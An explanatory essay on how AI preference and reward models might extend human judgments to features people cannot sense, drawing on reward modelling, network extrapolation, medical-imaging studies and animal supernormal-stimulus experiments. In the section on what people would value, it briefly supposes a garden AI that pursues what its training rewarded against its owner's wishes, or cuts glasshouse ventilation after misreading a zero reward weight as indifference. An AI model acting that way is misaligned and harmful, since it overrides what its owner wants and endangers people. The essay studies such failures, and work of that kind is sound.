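# Extending human preferences to stimuli and features humans cannot perceive

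## Machines that register what people cannot sense

Many AI systems work from a model of what people like. Developers build such a model by collecting human judgments, for instance by asking people which of two pictures they prefer, and then training a program to predict those judgments. People can judge only what they perceive, but the program can also use readings from ultraviolet cameras, infrared cameras and chemical sensors, as well as patterns spread too thinly over an image for any viewer to notice. The judgments therefore don't cover everything the system registers. This raises the question of what preferences the system should attribute to people when it detects a property no human can sense.

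Suppose an AI designs gardens. Its developers photographed several thousand flower beds, showed people the photographs in pairs, and recorded which bed each person liked better. The camera also captured ultraviolet light, which the people comparing the photographs never saw. Some petals that look plain yellow to a person carry strong ultraviolet patterns. Honeybees can see such patterns, as *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* (Eagleman and Perrotta, 2023) mentions in passing. Now the AI has to choose between two beds that look identical to people, one with bold ultraviolet markings and one without any.

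The people whose taste the AI learned may be indifferent, since the two beds look the same to them. Or they might prefer the marked petals if they could see them, given how much they like bold markings in visible colours. It could also be that the markings matter only because of the bees they attract, or that human taste does not extend to such markings and there is no right answer for the AI to find. Each of these views has some merit, and they would lead to different gardens.

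### How a preference model is trained

A preference model is trained on human choices or ratings to predict which of two things people would prefer. When developers use its score to train another system (here, the part of the AI that draws up planting plans), they call it a reward model. A feature is any property that the model represents and can use in its score, such as the share of red in a planting bed. An unperceived feature is one that the AI system registers but unaided human senses do not.

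The model gives each garden a single number, its score. To get from scores to choices, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the two scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them. If bed A scores 1.8 and bed B scores 1.0, the difference of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69, so the model predicts that about 69 people in 100 would pick A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Because only the difference matters, scores of 11.8 and 11.0 would also give 0.69, so a score on its own does not measure how much people like a bed.

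Training starts from more or less arbitrary scores and corrects them against the recorded choices. For each pair, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if the person picked A and 1.17 if the person picked B. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal weights to raise the chosen bed's score and lower the other's. The push is stronger when the model gave the choice a lower probability, in proportion to 0.31 if the person picked A and 0.69 if the person picked B. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle at values that predict the recorded choices about as well as the model allows.

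All of this concerns which bed people chose, not why they chose it. The model's score may depend on every feature in its input, including ultraviolet, but only what people saw could have affected their choices. Those choices may therefore leave the weight on ultraviolet undetermined.

The training range is the span of feature values, and of their combinations, found in the things people judged. Anything outside it is off-distribution. For example, a flower bed in familiar colours is off-distribution for the model if it has an ultraviolet pattern that none of the photographed flowers had, even though a visitor would find it ordinary.

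### Four kinds of unperceived feature

People fail to sense things for different reasons, and the reason makes a large difference to how hard the question is.

Some features that people cannot perceive still affect things they care about. Suppose a gas heater in the garden's glasshouse leaks carbon monoxide, which has no colour or smell and stops the blood from carrying oxygen. Nobody who compared photographs of glasshouses was choosing the one with less carbon monoxide, but visitors clearly want to leave the glasshouse alive. Clean air therefore has instrumental value for them, meaning that they value it for its effects on other things they value. Intrinsic value is the value a thing has for someone apart from its effects. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives a more everyday example. He values not having a scorpion in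 his bedroom, although he has never had occasion to show it, and he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin feels the same. On his account, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person cares about. For carbon monoxide, the first term is presumably zero and the second is large and negative.

Instruments make other features perceivable. A thermal camera shows infrared in false colours, so the garden's owner can see which walls give off the day's heat at night. Eagleman and Perrotta describe a wristband that turns readings from an infrared and an ultraviolet sensor into vibrations on the skin. Eagleman, wearing a wristband wired to an infrared detector, could easily find infrared cameras in the dark. Turning an unperceived feature into something people can sense is sensory translation. It gives people something to have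 preferences about, but it is far from obvious whether those preferences concern the infrared or only the vibrations or false colours.

A third case is the feature that only a creature with different senses could perceive as such. The wristband's wearer learns where ultraviolet is strong but still sees no new colour on the petal. Seeing one would require a change to the eye itself, and a comparable change has been made in monkeys. Eagleman and Perrotta recount an experiment in which researchers used a virus to deliver a gene for a red-detecting pigment to the retinas of colour-blind monkeys. After 20 weeks, the monkeys could tell apart colours they had previously confused. Learning about ultraviolet as a quantity that a sensor measures is therefore a separate question from seeing it as a colour, and people with ordinary eyes can do only the first.

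The last kind is statistical structure too faint or too high-dimensional for people to notice, such as a slight regularity in the angles of ten thousand leaves. The light from those leaves reaches the visitor's eye, but the visitor cannot pick out the pattern or put it into words. Such structure may affect people without their knowing it, which nobody would suspect of ultraviolet in a photograph that does not reproduce it. It is therefore the least clear-cut of the four kinds, but also the one with the most evidence that machines register it.

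### What machines find in medical images

The evidence comes mostly from medicine, where a specialist's failure to see something is easy to document. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017; journal version 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. On new patients, the networks distinguished men from women with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one group of patients, the networks' age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years if the mean age had been guessed for everyone. Heat maps for the prediction of sex highlighted mainly the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but did not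 show what about the disc differed between men and women.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) asked 26 ophthalmologists to tell male from female retinas in images. They got 51.6% right, where guessing would get 50%, and 31 people with no expertise did about as well. Before testing anyone, the researchers had trained a network on the same task, used visualisations of it to form 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ, and checked these on two new sets of images. Five were supported, including that men have longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc. After a short training session on these signs, the ophthalmologists got 65.9% right and the non-experts 66.2%.

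So people can learn to perceive, at least partly, a feature they could not perceive before. Whether a feature is perceived depends on the person and the time, and the garden's owner might likewise learn to notice something about leaf angles. The gain was modest, though. The network used to teach people was built from only about 3,300 images and reached an AUC of 0.73. People seem to have learned roughly what that network could detect, which is much less than larger networks detect. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, examined eyes damaged by diabetes in men and women matched for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. Sex was still predictable, with an AUC of 0.75, and the heat maps highlighted different parts of the retina in women and in men.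 It remains unclear which features in those regions indicate sex.

Race in X-rays has proved harder to explain. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally think is impossible, and got AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. They then tested the obvious explanations. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and predicting it from the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which carry information about bone density, hardly changed the results, and one ninth of the image usually worked almost as well as the whole. The networks could still predict race after a filter had removed everything but fine texture from the images. *Reading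 Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that radiologists could not tell that these filtered images were X-rays. The team never found a feature that explains the result.

That study did not give radiologists the same test, but *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did, using 480 chest X-rays balanced by sex, age and race. Three radiologists, each with over ten years of experience in chest imaging, did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race. The model's AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.78. It had learned from X-rays and their written reports, without explicit demographic labels, and nobody intended it to register race, which may be the most telling detail here. The researchers only had to fit a simple classifier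 to the model's internal features to extract the information.

Researchers still dispute what the machines detect in these images, and some of it may have little to do with bodies. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart across hospitals. Predictions of race were weaker, generalized poorly across hospitals, and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ, found details such as where doctors had placed catheters and breathing tubes, and concludes that non-biological cues largely drive the prediction of race. I don't think this evidence supports so strong a conclusion.

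Two sets of images can differ in ways that a classifier doesn't rely on, and the networks of Gichoya and colleagues still worked when the training data came from a single hospital or a single make of equipment. But the signal can be very crude. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites work by Burns and colleagues that identified race using only a count of the pixels in each shade of grey, with all anatomy discarded.

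The same paper warns that a model that can detect race does not necessarily use it to make a diagnosis. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) tested this for age and sex in six medical image models. Removing information about age and sex from a model's features made its disease predictions worse in all 12 settings, by up to 0.09 AUC. This might mean that the model was using age as a stand-in for disease, or that ageing and disease change the image in similar ways. To tell these apart, Sharma paired sick patients with healthy ones of similar age and, where the numbers allowed, the same sex, so that age and sex no longer predicted the diagnosis. The loss then fell below 0.005 AUC, the smallest the test could detect, which suggests that the model was using age as a stand-in. One dataset yielded only 79 pairs, so its result deserves less weight.

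Only part of this carries over to gardens, because these models learned facts about patients, not what people like. They do show that a trained model can register structure that specialists miss, even when nobody intends it to, and that this structure can affect a score meant for something else. A preference model could pick up an ultraviolet pattern in the same way if the pattern tended to occur in flowers people like. The X-ray results don't show whether people would care about the pattern.

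### What people would value and what an AI would do

De Font-Reaulx separates the question of what people would value from the question of whether an AI would act on it. He uses V for what a person values and V′ for the AI's representation of it, and assumes for the sake of argument that the AI's goal is to maximise V′. Without that assumption, a garden AI might accurately represent that its owner cares nothing for ultraviolet and still fill the beds with ultraviolet markings because its training rewarded something else. An AI that served its owner faithfully might plant the same beds because its V′ was wrong.

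This section covers the first question, which is what people's values imply about features they cannot sense and how well a model could capture that. Working out what someone's values imply for cases they never applied them to is called value extrapolation. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, which lets people value things they have never thought about. The definition works well for scorpions, but it is hard to say what would count as encountering ultraviolet petals. In one sense, the owner who stands in front of the flower has already encountered the pattern, and has no opinion of it. The same owner might find the pattern mildly interesting when wearing a vibrating wristband, and beautiful or garish with an extra kind of light receptor in the eye. These are different judgments by arguably the same person, and the definition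 does not settle which one the AI should try to predict.

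## What human ratings can settle about an unperceived feature

How much human ratings reveal about ultraviolet depends on how ultraviolet varied among the flower beds people rated. This is easiest to see in a very simple preference model, which scores a bed as

s = wv + zu

Here v is the boldness of the visible markings, u is the boldness of the ultraviolet markings, and w and z are weights that training has to find. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, which for beds A and B is

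s(A) − s(B) = w(v(A) − v(B)) + z(u(A) − u(B))

People's choices can therefore affect z only through the last term.

### If ultraviolet never varied

If every photographed bed has the same ultraviolet reading, then u(A) − u(B) is zero for every pair and z drops out, so the model fits the choices equally well whether z is 0, 3 or −100. Ratings train a model only on differences between rewards, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, so they cannot correct a term that is the same for both beds.

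Each training step changes the weight z in proportion to the difference in ultraviolet, which is zero, so z stays at its starting value, usually a small random number. Suppose z started at −0.3, and the AI now considers a bed whose ultraviolet reading is 5 units higher than in the photographs. The score falls by 1.5, and the model predicts that only 18% of people would choose this bed over one that looks identical. The raters' preferences had no effect on that prediction. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which would shrink z to 0, but that 0 would come from the penalty, not from the raters.

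The same thing happens if ultraviolet varies across the collection but never within a pair, for example because the developers compared roses only with roses and sunflowers only with sunflowers. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the general point that learned scores can be meaningfully compared only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

### If ultraviolet always matched the visible markings

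Now suppose bold visible markings always came with equally bold ultraviolet markings, so that u = v in every photograph. The score becomes (w + z)v, so the ratings determine only the sum of the weights. If a sum of 1 fits people's choices, any w and z that add up to 1 fit them equally well.

The splits give different scores to any bed whose two features differ. A new bed with v = 1 and u = 5 scores w + 5z, which equals 1 + 4z because w + z = 1. The table compares it with a familiar bed that has v = 1 and u = 1, which scores 1 under every split.

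| w | z | Score of the new bed | Predicted share choosing the new bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 12% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 88% |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 98% |

More photographs of the same kind would not help to choose between these rows. A standard penalty on large weights would, because it usually grows with the sum of their squares. That sum is 1 if all the weight is on one feature and 0.5 if the weight is split evenly, so the model ends up near the third row. (The penalty also pulls the total slightly below 1, which makes no difference here.)

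That result depends on the choice of units, not on human values. If the camera reported ultraviolet in units a tenth the size, every reading would be ten times larger, so a much smaller weight would have the same effect. The same penalty would then give ultraviolet about 99% of the combined influence, and the new bed would score 4.96. With units ten times the original size, ultraviolet would get about 1% and the bed would score 1.04. Developers often rescale features to a common spread first, which restores the even split, but this is a convention too. An AI could also consider all the splits when it plans, instead of settling on one.

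For a visitor with ordinary eyes, the second row is correct because the two beds look the same, so about half of visitors would pick each. We know this from the biology of the eye, not from the ratings. Developers could use that knowledge to set z to 0 by hand, and the model would then correctly predict what people choose when they cannot see ultraviolet. The AI would still not learn whether people have any reason to want the markings. Developers may not even know whether people respond to the faint regularity in leaf angles, so they could not safely fix its weight this way.

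### If ultraviolet varied on its own

The best case for the developers is a collection in which ultraviolet varied independently of everything visible. People could not have used ultraviolet in choosing, so training puts the weight z near 0, and closer to 0 with more pairs. In this case the ratings determine the weight, but not why it is 0.

Suppose the developers had instead recorded the carbon monoxide level in each glasshouse they photographed. If it varied independently of how the glasshouses looked, its weight would also be near 0. An AI that took this as indifference might cut ventilation to save money, even though the raters just didn't know the carbon monoxide levels. The raters may really be indifferent to ultraviolet, but the ratings would look the same in both cases.

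Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analyses this ambiguity for ratings of AI outputs. A comparison can be hard because the two options are close in value, or because the difference between them is hidden, and a standard preference model treats both as a small difference in value. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one option over the other (which the Bradley–Terry formula equates with the difference in scores) are

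η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in value the rater would find after taking in all the relevant information, β is how much attention the rater gives that difference, and η is any default tendency, such as picking the photograph on the left. With no default tendency, a rater with full attention chooses each option half the time when Δ = 0, and a rater with β = 0 does the same whether Δ is 0, 4 or −4.

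Collecting more ratings helps only if β is above zero. The number of ratings needed to tell whether Δ is positive or negative is proportional to 1/β², so cutting attention to a tenth means collecting about a hundred times as many. Xing also proves that if defaults can differ from pair to pair, any values for the options can fit the observed choices exactly under some set of defaults. In that case, neither a larger model nor more ratings of the same kind can separate value from attention and habit.

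Uneven attention can even put options in the wrong order, which matters for structure that people half notice. In one of Xing's examples, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Most people choose the better option in every pair, but they notice the difference between B and C much more readily than the other two differences. B therefore beats C by a wide margin, while A beats B and C only narrowly, and a standard preference model fitted to all three pairs ranks B above A. Votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers, are inconsistent in the way uneven attention would produce, and more so than chance explains. Pooling voters with different tastes can have the same effect, so the votes don't establish that attention is the cause.

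Ultraviolet is a more extreme case than the ones Xing discusses, since no amount of attention would reveal it. Δ may also have no single value, since the same person might judge the petals differently if they sensed ultraviolet through a wristband rather than a new light receptor.

### What neural networks add

Real preference models are neural networks, whose scores need not change linearly with their inputs. A network's score can change with ultraviolet one way between readings of 0 and 1 and quite differently at 5, so even data in which ultraviolet varies independently don't determine the scores outside the range they cover. Outside that range, the score depends on the network's design and training as well as the data.

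*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied simple networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. Outside the training range, the networks' predictions quickly became straight lines along any direction from the origin, whatever the true function was. The paper proves this for infinitely wide two-layer networks that learn by minimising squared error, and its experiments found the same pattern in networks of many depths and widths. Preference models are trained with a different penalty, so the proof applies to them only by analogy.

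When the true function was linear, the networks extrapolated well if the training examples covered every direction. They did much worse if one input had always had the same value, as in the case where ultraviolet never varied. Missing combinations of inputs also cause trouble. Xu and colleagues give the example of a collection of images in which camels appear only in deserts. Visible markings that always come with ultraviolet ones are a similar case.

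Networks with layer normalisation, a common step that rescales the signals within a layer to a standard size, extrapolate differently. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks, one such step anywhere keeps the average output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In experiments on three simple curves, networks without layer normalisation continued the trend from the edge of the training data, while those with it soon levelled off.

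The guarantee comes partly from the training procedure. Ziomek and colleagues show that some settings of the weights fit the training data as well as possible and still give unlimited outputs, even with layer normalisation. Gradual training from a random start keeps networks away from these settings.

With complex inputs such as photographs, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this tendency when they tested networks on eight image and text datasets. The constant was often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs seem to produce weaker signals inside the network, so terms that don't depend on the input come to dominate. Exceptions included images deliberately altered to mislead the network.

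A drift towards the best blind guess has no clear meaning for a preference model, because only differences between scores matter and so no constant score is better than any other. The ratings also give no reason to expect the drift to end at a score that is neutral compared with familiar beds.

So three networks could give matching scores for every photographed bed but different scores for a bed with strong ultraviolet markings. The first might extend a slight upward trend until the markings outweigh everything else, the second might level off, and the third might drift to a score unrelated to the markings. In all three cases, the AI would get an ordinary-looking number. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes confident errors on unfamiliar inputs to the network performing the same operation on them as on familiar ones, so nothing in its output marks the answer as a guess.

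How developers present the input also matters. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained two identical networks on a short stretch of a sine wave. One received the raw position x, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3% within the training range. Beyond it, the first network's error was 156% and the second's was still 0.3%. The second network succeeded because sin x and cos x repeat, which built in the assumption that the curve does too. If the true curve had been a polynomial that stays within about 1% of the sine wave over the training range, the same assumption would have led to an error of nearly 100% beyond that range.

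Extrapolation may still work. *Into the danger zone* (2026) cites growing evidence that trained networks often generalise much further from their data than pessimistic theory implies. It also derives guarantees about how far they can generalise, but these depend on assumptions about how regular the true function is. Aguilar and colleagues could also check their networks against a known sine wave. No such curve is known for people's liking of ultraviolet markings, and it is doubtful that one exists.

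### Why behaviour does not determine preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour would not be enough to infer their preferences. If they are right, developers could not get around these limits by observing everything people do instead of relying on ratings of photographs. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

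Suppose the garden's owner always picks the boldest bed. This fits an owner who likes bold beds and chooses well, but it fits equally well an owner who hates bold beds and always chooses the worst option available. We have little reason to dismiss the second explanation as needlessly complicated. By the standard measure, the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, it is hardly more complicated than the first, because it only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner. An even simpler explanation is that the owner wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how they reason that observation alone cannot supply.

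Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complicated than the simplest one. This part of their argument is open to dispute, because their support for it is mostly qualitative. Critics reply that similar reasoning would show that simplicity cannot guide physicists to the laws of nature, a conclusion few people would accept. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a difference between the two cases. If two physical theories make identical predictions, we can use either one. But if two accounts of a person's preferences make identical predictions, an AI could still do very different things depending on which one it maximised.

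A planner that cannot take ultraviolet into account accurately describes a human, and it produces the same choices whether ultraviolet has positive, negative or no value for the person. For ultraviolet, then, the argument doesn't need an owner who always chooses the worst option. We can usually infer each other's preferences because we share assumptions, for example that people mostly pick what they like from what they can see. This assumption works well for red petals but doesn't apply to ultraviolet ones. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) note in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that some of the necessary assumptions concern how preferences should extend to new and unexpected situations, and that writing out a full list of assumptions by hand would be prohibitively complex.

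Better assumptions about how people choose can sometimes make preferences recoverable. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two assumptions about how people choose between short clips of an agent's behaviour. Developers usually assume that people favour the clip with more total reward, and the researchers prove that under this assumption, even infinitely many comparisons can fail to identify the reward function. If people instead favour the clip that comes closer to the best possible decisions, infinitely many comparisons are enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour. However, this requires people to recognise good decisions, and a rater cannot tell from a photograph whether a decision about ultraviolet or carbon monoxide is good.

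### What stays fixed when new outcomes come into view

Economists have studied the related problem of how a rational person's preferences should change when they become aware of something new. In ordinary Bayesian learning, a person starts with a complete list of possibilities and uses evidence to rule some out. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) model the opposite process, where the list grows. One of their examples is syphilis, which Europeans could not have counted among the possible consequences of sex before the voyages to America.

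In Karni and Vierø's theory, a state of the world specifies the outcome of each available act. With two acts and two possible outcomes, there are four states. If a person discovers a third outcome, there are nine. Karni and Vierø assume that the discovery doesn't change how the person ranks gambles over the old outcomes, or acts when only the old states matter. From these assumptions and the usual axioms of expected utility, they prove that the relative probabilities of the old states stay the same. If two states had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the new states now take up 0.2 in total, the old ones fall to 0.48 and 0.32, still a ratio of 3 to 2.

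The theory does not determine how probable the new states are or how good the new outcome is. The new utility function has to agree with the old one on the old outcomes, but it can take any value on the new one. If bare soil was worth 0 to the garden's owner and a yellow bed was worth 1, both keep those values, while the experience of seeing ultraviolet petals could be worth 5, 0.2 or −3. This value is unconstrained, much like the weight z when ultraviolet never varied.

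The two economists' follow-up, *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), quotes a complaint Kelvin Lancaster made in 1966 about traditional consumer theory. When a new good appears, a complete map of someone's preferences among the old goods provides "absolutely no information about the new preference map". Reverse Bayesianism improves on this by carrying over attitudes to risk and relative probabilities, but it leaves the value of the new good open. Karni and Vierø (2016) also assign a utility to consequences that people cannot yet imagine, based on how the prospect of discovering them affects choices. That utility could capture whether the owner welcomes or dreads surprises in general, but not whether the owner would like ultraviolet.

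Gaining ultraviolet vision would also split old outcomes in two, which Karni and Vierø's theory doesn't cover because it adds new outcomes and leaves the old ones intact. A yellow bed, for example, would become either a yellow bed with ultraviolet markings or one without. If the yellow bed was worth 1, the marked version might now be worth 1.5 and the plain one 0.5, or the reverse, and the theory has no rule for deciding which of them, if either, keeps the old value.

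## Animal experiments on exaggerated and unfamiliar signals

Karni and Vierø's theory does not determine how much the garden's owner would enjoy ultraviolet petals, but biologists can observe how animals' existing preferences apply to something new. For more than seventy years they have shown animals signals that are bigger, brighter or stranger than anything the species meets in nature, and recorded how strongly the animals respond. The animals can nearly always sense these signals, so the experiments mostly test features outside the range that shaped a preference, and only occasionally features beyond the senses.

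### Gull chicks and oversized eggs

Adult herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red spot on the lower half. Chicks peck at the spot, and the parent brings up food. To find out what triggers the pecking, the zoologists Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck (1950) showed chicks model heads and bills and compared how often they pecked at each. They concluded that the sight of the red spot stimulates the chicks' feeding response, according to Collias and Collias, who studied the same behaviour in Franklin's gulls.

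Chicks pecked more at one of the models, a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end, than at a parent's bill, even though the rod hardly resembled a gull. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved or was learned.

Birds make similar mistakes with eggs. Konrad Lorenz and Tinbergen found that many birds would rather sit on a model egg that was larger or more boldly marked than their own. Small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey speckles chose bright blue dummies with black dots, even when the dummies were so large that the birds kept sliding off.

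Such responses make sense if natural selection works a little like training on a limited set of examples. Songbirds that ignored their eggs left few descendants, but preferring an egg too big to sit on harmed hardly any birds, because nests almost never contained one. Freeman (1998) similarly suggests in *Butterflies as Signal Receivers* that inputs a neural network has not been trained on could represent signals that selection has never acted on.

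The best-known gull finding, on the colour of the spot, is more complicated than textbooks suggest. In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated and extended the experiments. According to a news story reposted on *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, chicks tested with Tinbergen's original procedure again pecked more at black spots than at red ones. But Tinbergen had not shown every colour equally often, and when ten Cate's team did so, the chicks tended to favour red, as Tinbergen had believed. Ten Cate also traced how Tinbergen's account of the study changed over the years, and an abstract reproduced by Machteld (2013) relates the changes to "expectancy biases", the tendency of researchers to find what they expect. The preference for red seems to be real, but the number of pecks depends partly on how the experimenter presents the models.

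Gull chicks' pecking response is also much less selective at hatching than it later becomes. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, found that inexperienced chicks pecked at a wide range of objects but adjusted quickly with experience. Velando, Kim and Noguera (2013), in *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, found that the size of the spot on a dummy head strongly influenced how intensely chicks begged, even when it varied only within the range found in nature.

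### Butterflies that prefer a faster flutter

The silver-washed fritillary is an orange woodland butterfly with black markings. In 1958 the German zoologist Dietrich Magnus published experiments on what attracts the males, which Freeman describes in English. Magnus mounted paper models on a rotating arm in the field and recorded which ones wild males approached. The shape of a model made no difference, but larger models attracted more males, and a rich orange attracted the most. Males approached a model with no black markings as readily as one with the normal pattern, while coarser black markings put them off. Magnus suggested that a male at a distance cannot make out the pattern and responds to the overall colour.

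He then varied how fast the models fluttered. Males always preferred the faster flutter, up to the mechanism's limit of 40 cycles per second, so Magnus built a new mechanism that spun a model around its own axis. The males' attraction kept growing up to 50 revolutions per second and disappeared above that. He assumed that they had reached their flicker fusion frequency, the rate at which separate flashes blend into a steady image. Skippers, a different family of butterflies, still flew at models spinning much faster, and large numbers of them died when they hit the apparatus.

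The exact limit is uncertain. *Adult : Mate Location and Courtship*, a page by Learn Butterflies, describes Magnus's ideal female as plain orange, up to four times the size of the male, and fluttering about 120 times a second. The two accounts may differ partly because they count different things. A flat model turning on its axis shows a broad face twice per revolution, so 50 revolutions would produce about 100 flashes. In both accounts, males preferred a flutter much faster than a real female's.

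In Freeman's own fieldwork, the apparent preference of male butterflies depended on which behaviour she recorded. In a wood near Winchester, she pinned up a dead male and a dead female half a metre apart and waited for wild males. Males of this species look a brighter orange than females, and 24 of 32 approaches were to the dead male. But the wild males landed in only 4 of those 24 cases, compared with 6 of the 8 approaches to the female, probably because they could smell the difference up close. A preference model would predict that these butterflies prefer males if it were trained on approaches, but females if it were trained on landings.

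### How peak shift works

Animals also show exaggerated responses with preferences they learn in the laboratory, where experimenters know exactly what the training covered. A pigeon that gets food for pecking at a green light will also peck at slightly different greens, but less as the difference grows. This pattern is called a generalization gradient, a curve showing how strongly an animal or person responds as a stimulus becomes less like the one used in training.

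In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson reported peak shift in pigeons. The birds learned that one colour brought food and a similar colour did not. They then pecked most at a third colour instead of the rewarded one, even though it had never brought them any food. This colour lay beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one.

A common explanation comes from the psychologist Kenneth Spence. Reward creates a curve of excitation around one colour, lack of reward creates a curve of inhibition around the other, and the animal's response is the difference between the two. Suppose the rewarded light has a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm) and the unrewarded one 560 nm. If both curves are bell-shaped with a spread of 15 nm, and inhibition is 0.6 times as strong as excitation, the response to a wavelength x is

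R(x) = exp(−(x − 550)² / 450) − 0.6 exp(−(x − 560)² / 450)

The 450 is twice the square of 15. These numbers are for illustration and are not Hanson's measurements.

| Wavelength | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 nm | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| 530 nm | 0.411 | 0.081 | 0.330 |
| 544 nm | 0.923 | 0.340 | 0.583 |
| 550 nm (rewarded) | 1.000 | 0.480 | 0.520 |
| 560 nm (unrewarded) | 0.801 | 0.600 | 0.201 |

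The response peaks near 544 nm, where it is about 12% stronger than at the rewarded wavelength. The excitation curve is almost flat at its 550 nm peak, while the inhibition curve is steep there, so a small step towards shorter wavelengths reduces inhibition much more than excitation. At still shorter wavelengths excitation falls too, and by 500 nm there is almost no response. In this model, a learned preference extends a few nanometres past the training range and then fades.

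Real animals don't always behave as the calculation predicts. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, Strang and Muth (2023) trained bumblebees on artificial flowers, using six colours from green to blue, labelled A to F. In the first experiment, flowers of colour C held sugar water and those of colour F held plain water. Once a bee chose correctly at least eight times out of ten, it went to a display of 24 flowers without sugar, four of each colour, where the researchers recorded its first 20 visits.

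The bees visited B, which they had never seen in training, about as often as C. B lies on the opposite side of C from F, so this is the direction peak shift predicts, but the effect was weak, since the bees did not visit B more often than C. It seemed even weaker in bees given a drop of strong sugar water just before the test. They made about 1.5 fewer visits to B than the other bees, a difference just short of statistical significance.

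In a second experiment the bees trained on C alone, with no unrewarded colour. They spread their visits widely and showed no peak shift, as Spence's account predicts. The third experiment is harder to explain with a simple version of that account. The rewarded colour was now D, which is closer to the unrewarded F, and the bees again showed no peak shift. They made about three more visits to D than to C, its neighbour on the side away from F. Strang and Muth think that learning a finer distinction may have narrowed both curves until they no longer overlapped. Similarly, in the pigeon example, the peak would move by less than 1 nm if both curves had a spread of 5 nm instead of 15.

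This makes it harder to predict preferences from peak shift. The size of the shift depends on the widths of the two curves, and training can change those widths. Knowing which colours a bee accepted and refused is therefore not enough to predict how far its preference will shift.

### Gradients that peak and gradients that keep rising

Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist argued in a 2003 review of research on generalization that colour is a special case. In the terms Strang and Muth use, hue is a rearrangement dimension, which means that changing it alters the mix of receptors that respond. Gradients for hue typically rise to a peak and then fall. Brightness is an intensity dimension, which means that changing it alters how strongly the same receptors respond. On an intensity dimension, animals may respond more to higher intensities, including ones well above any they met in training.

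The two kinds of gradient can be hard to tell apart near the training range, but they soon diverge beyond it. Suppose people liked beds with visible markings of boldness 1 better than beds with none, and never saw anything bolder. Both a bell-shaped curve and a straight line rising from zero would fit this preference. If the bell curve is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1, a bed of boldness 5 gets about 0.03% of the peak response. On the straight line, the same bed gets five times the response to a bed of boldness 1.

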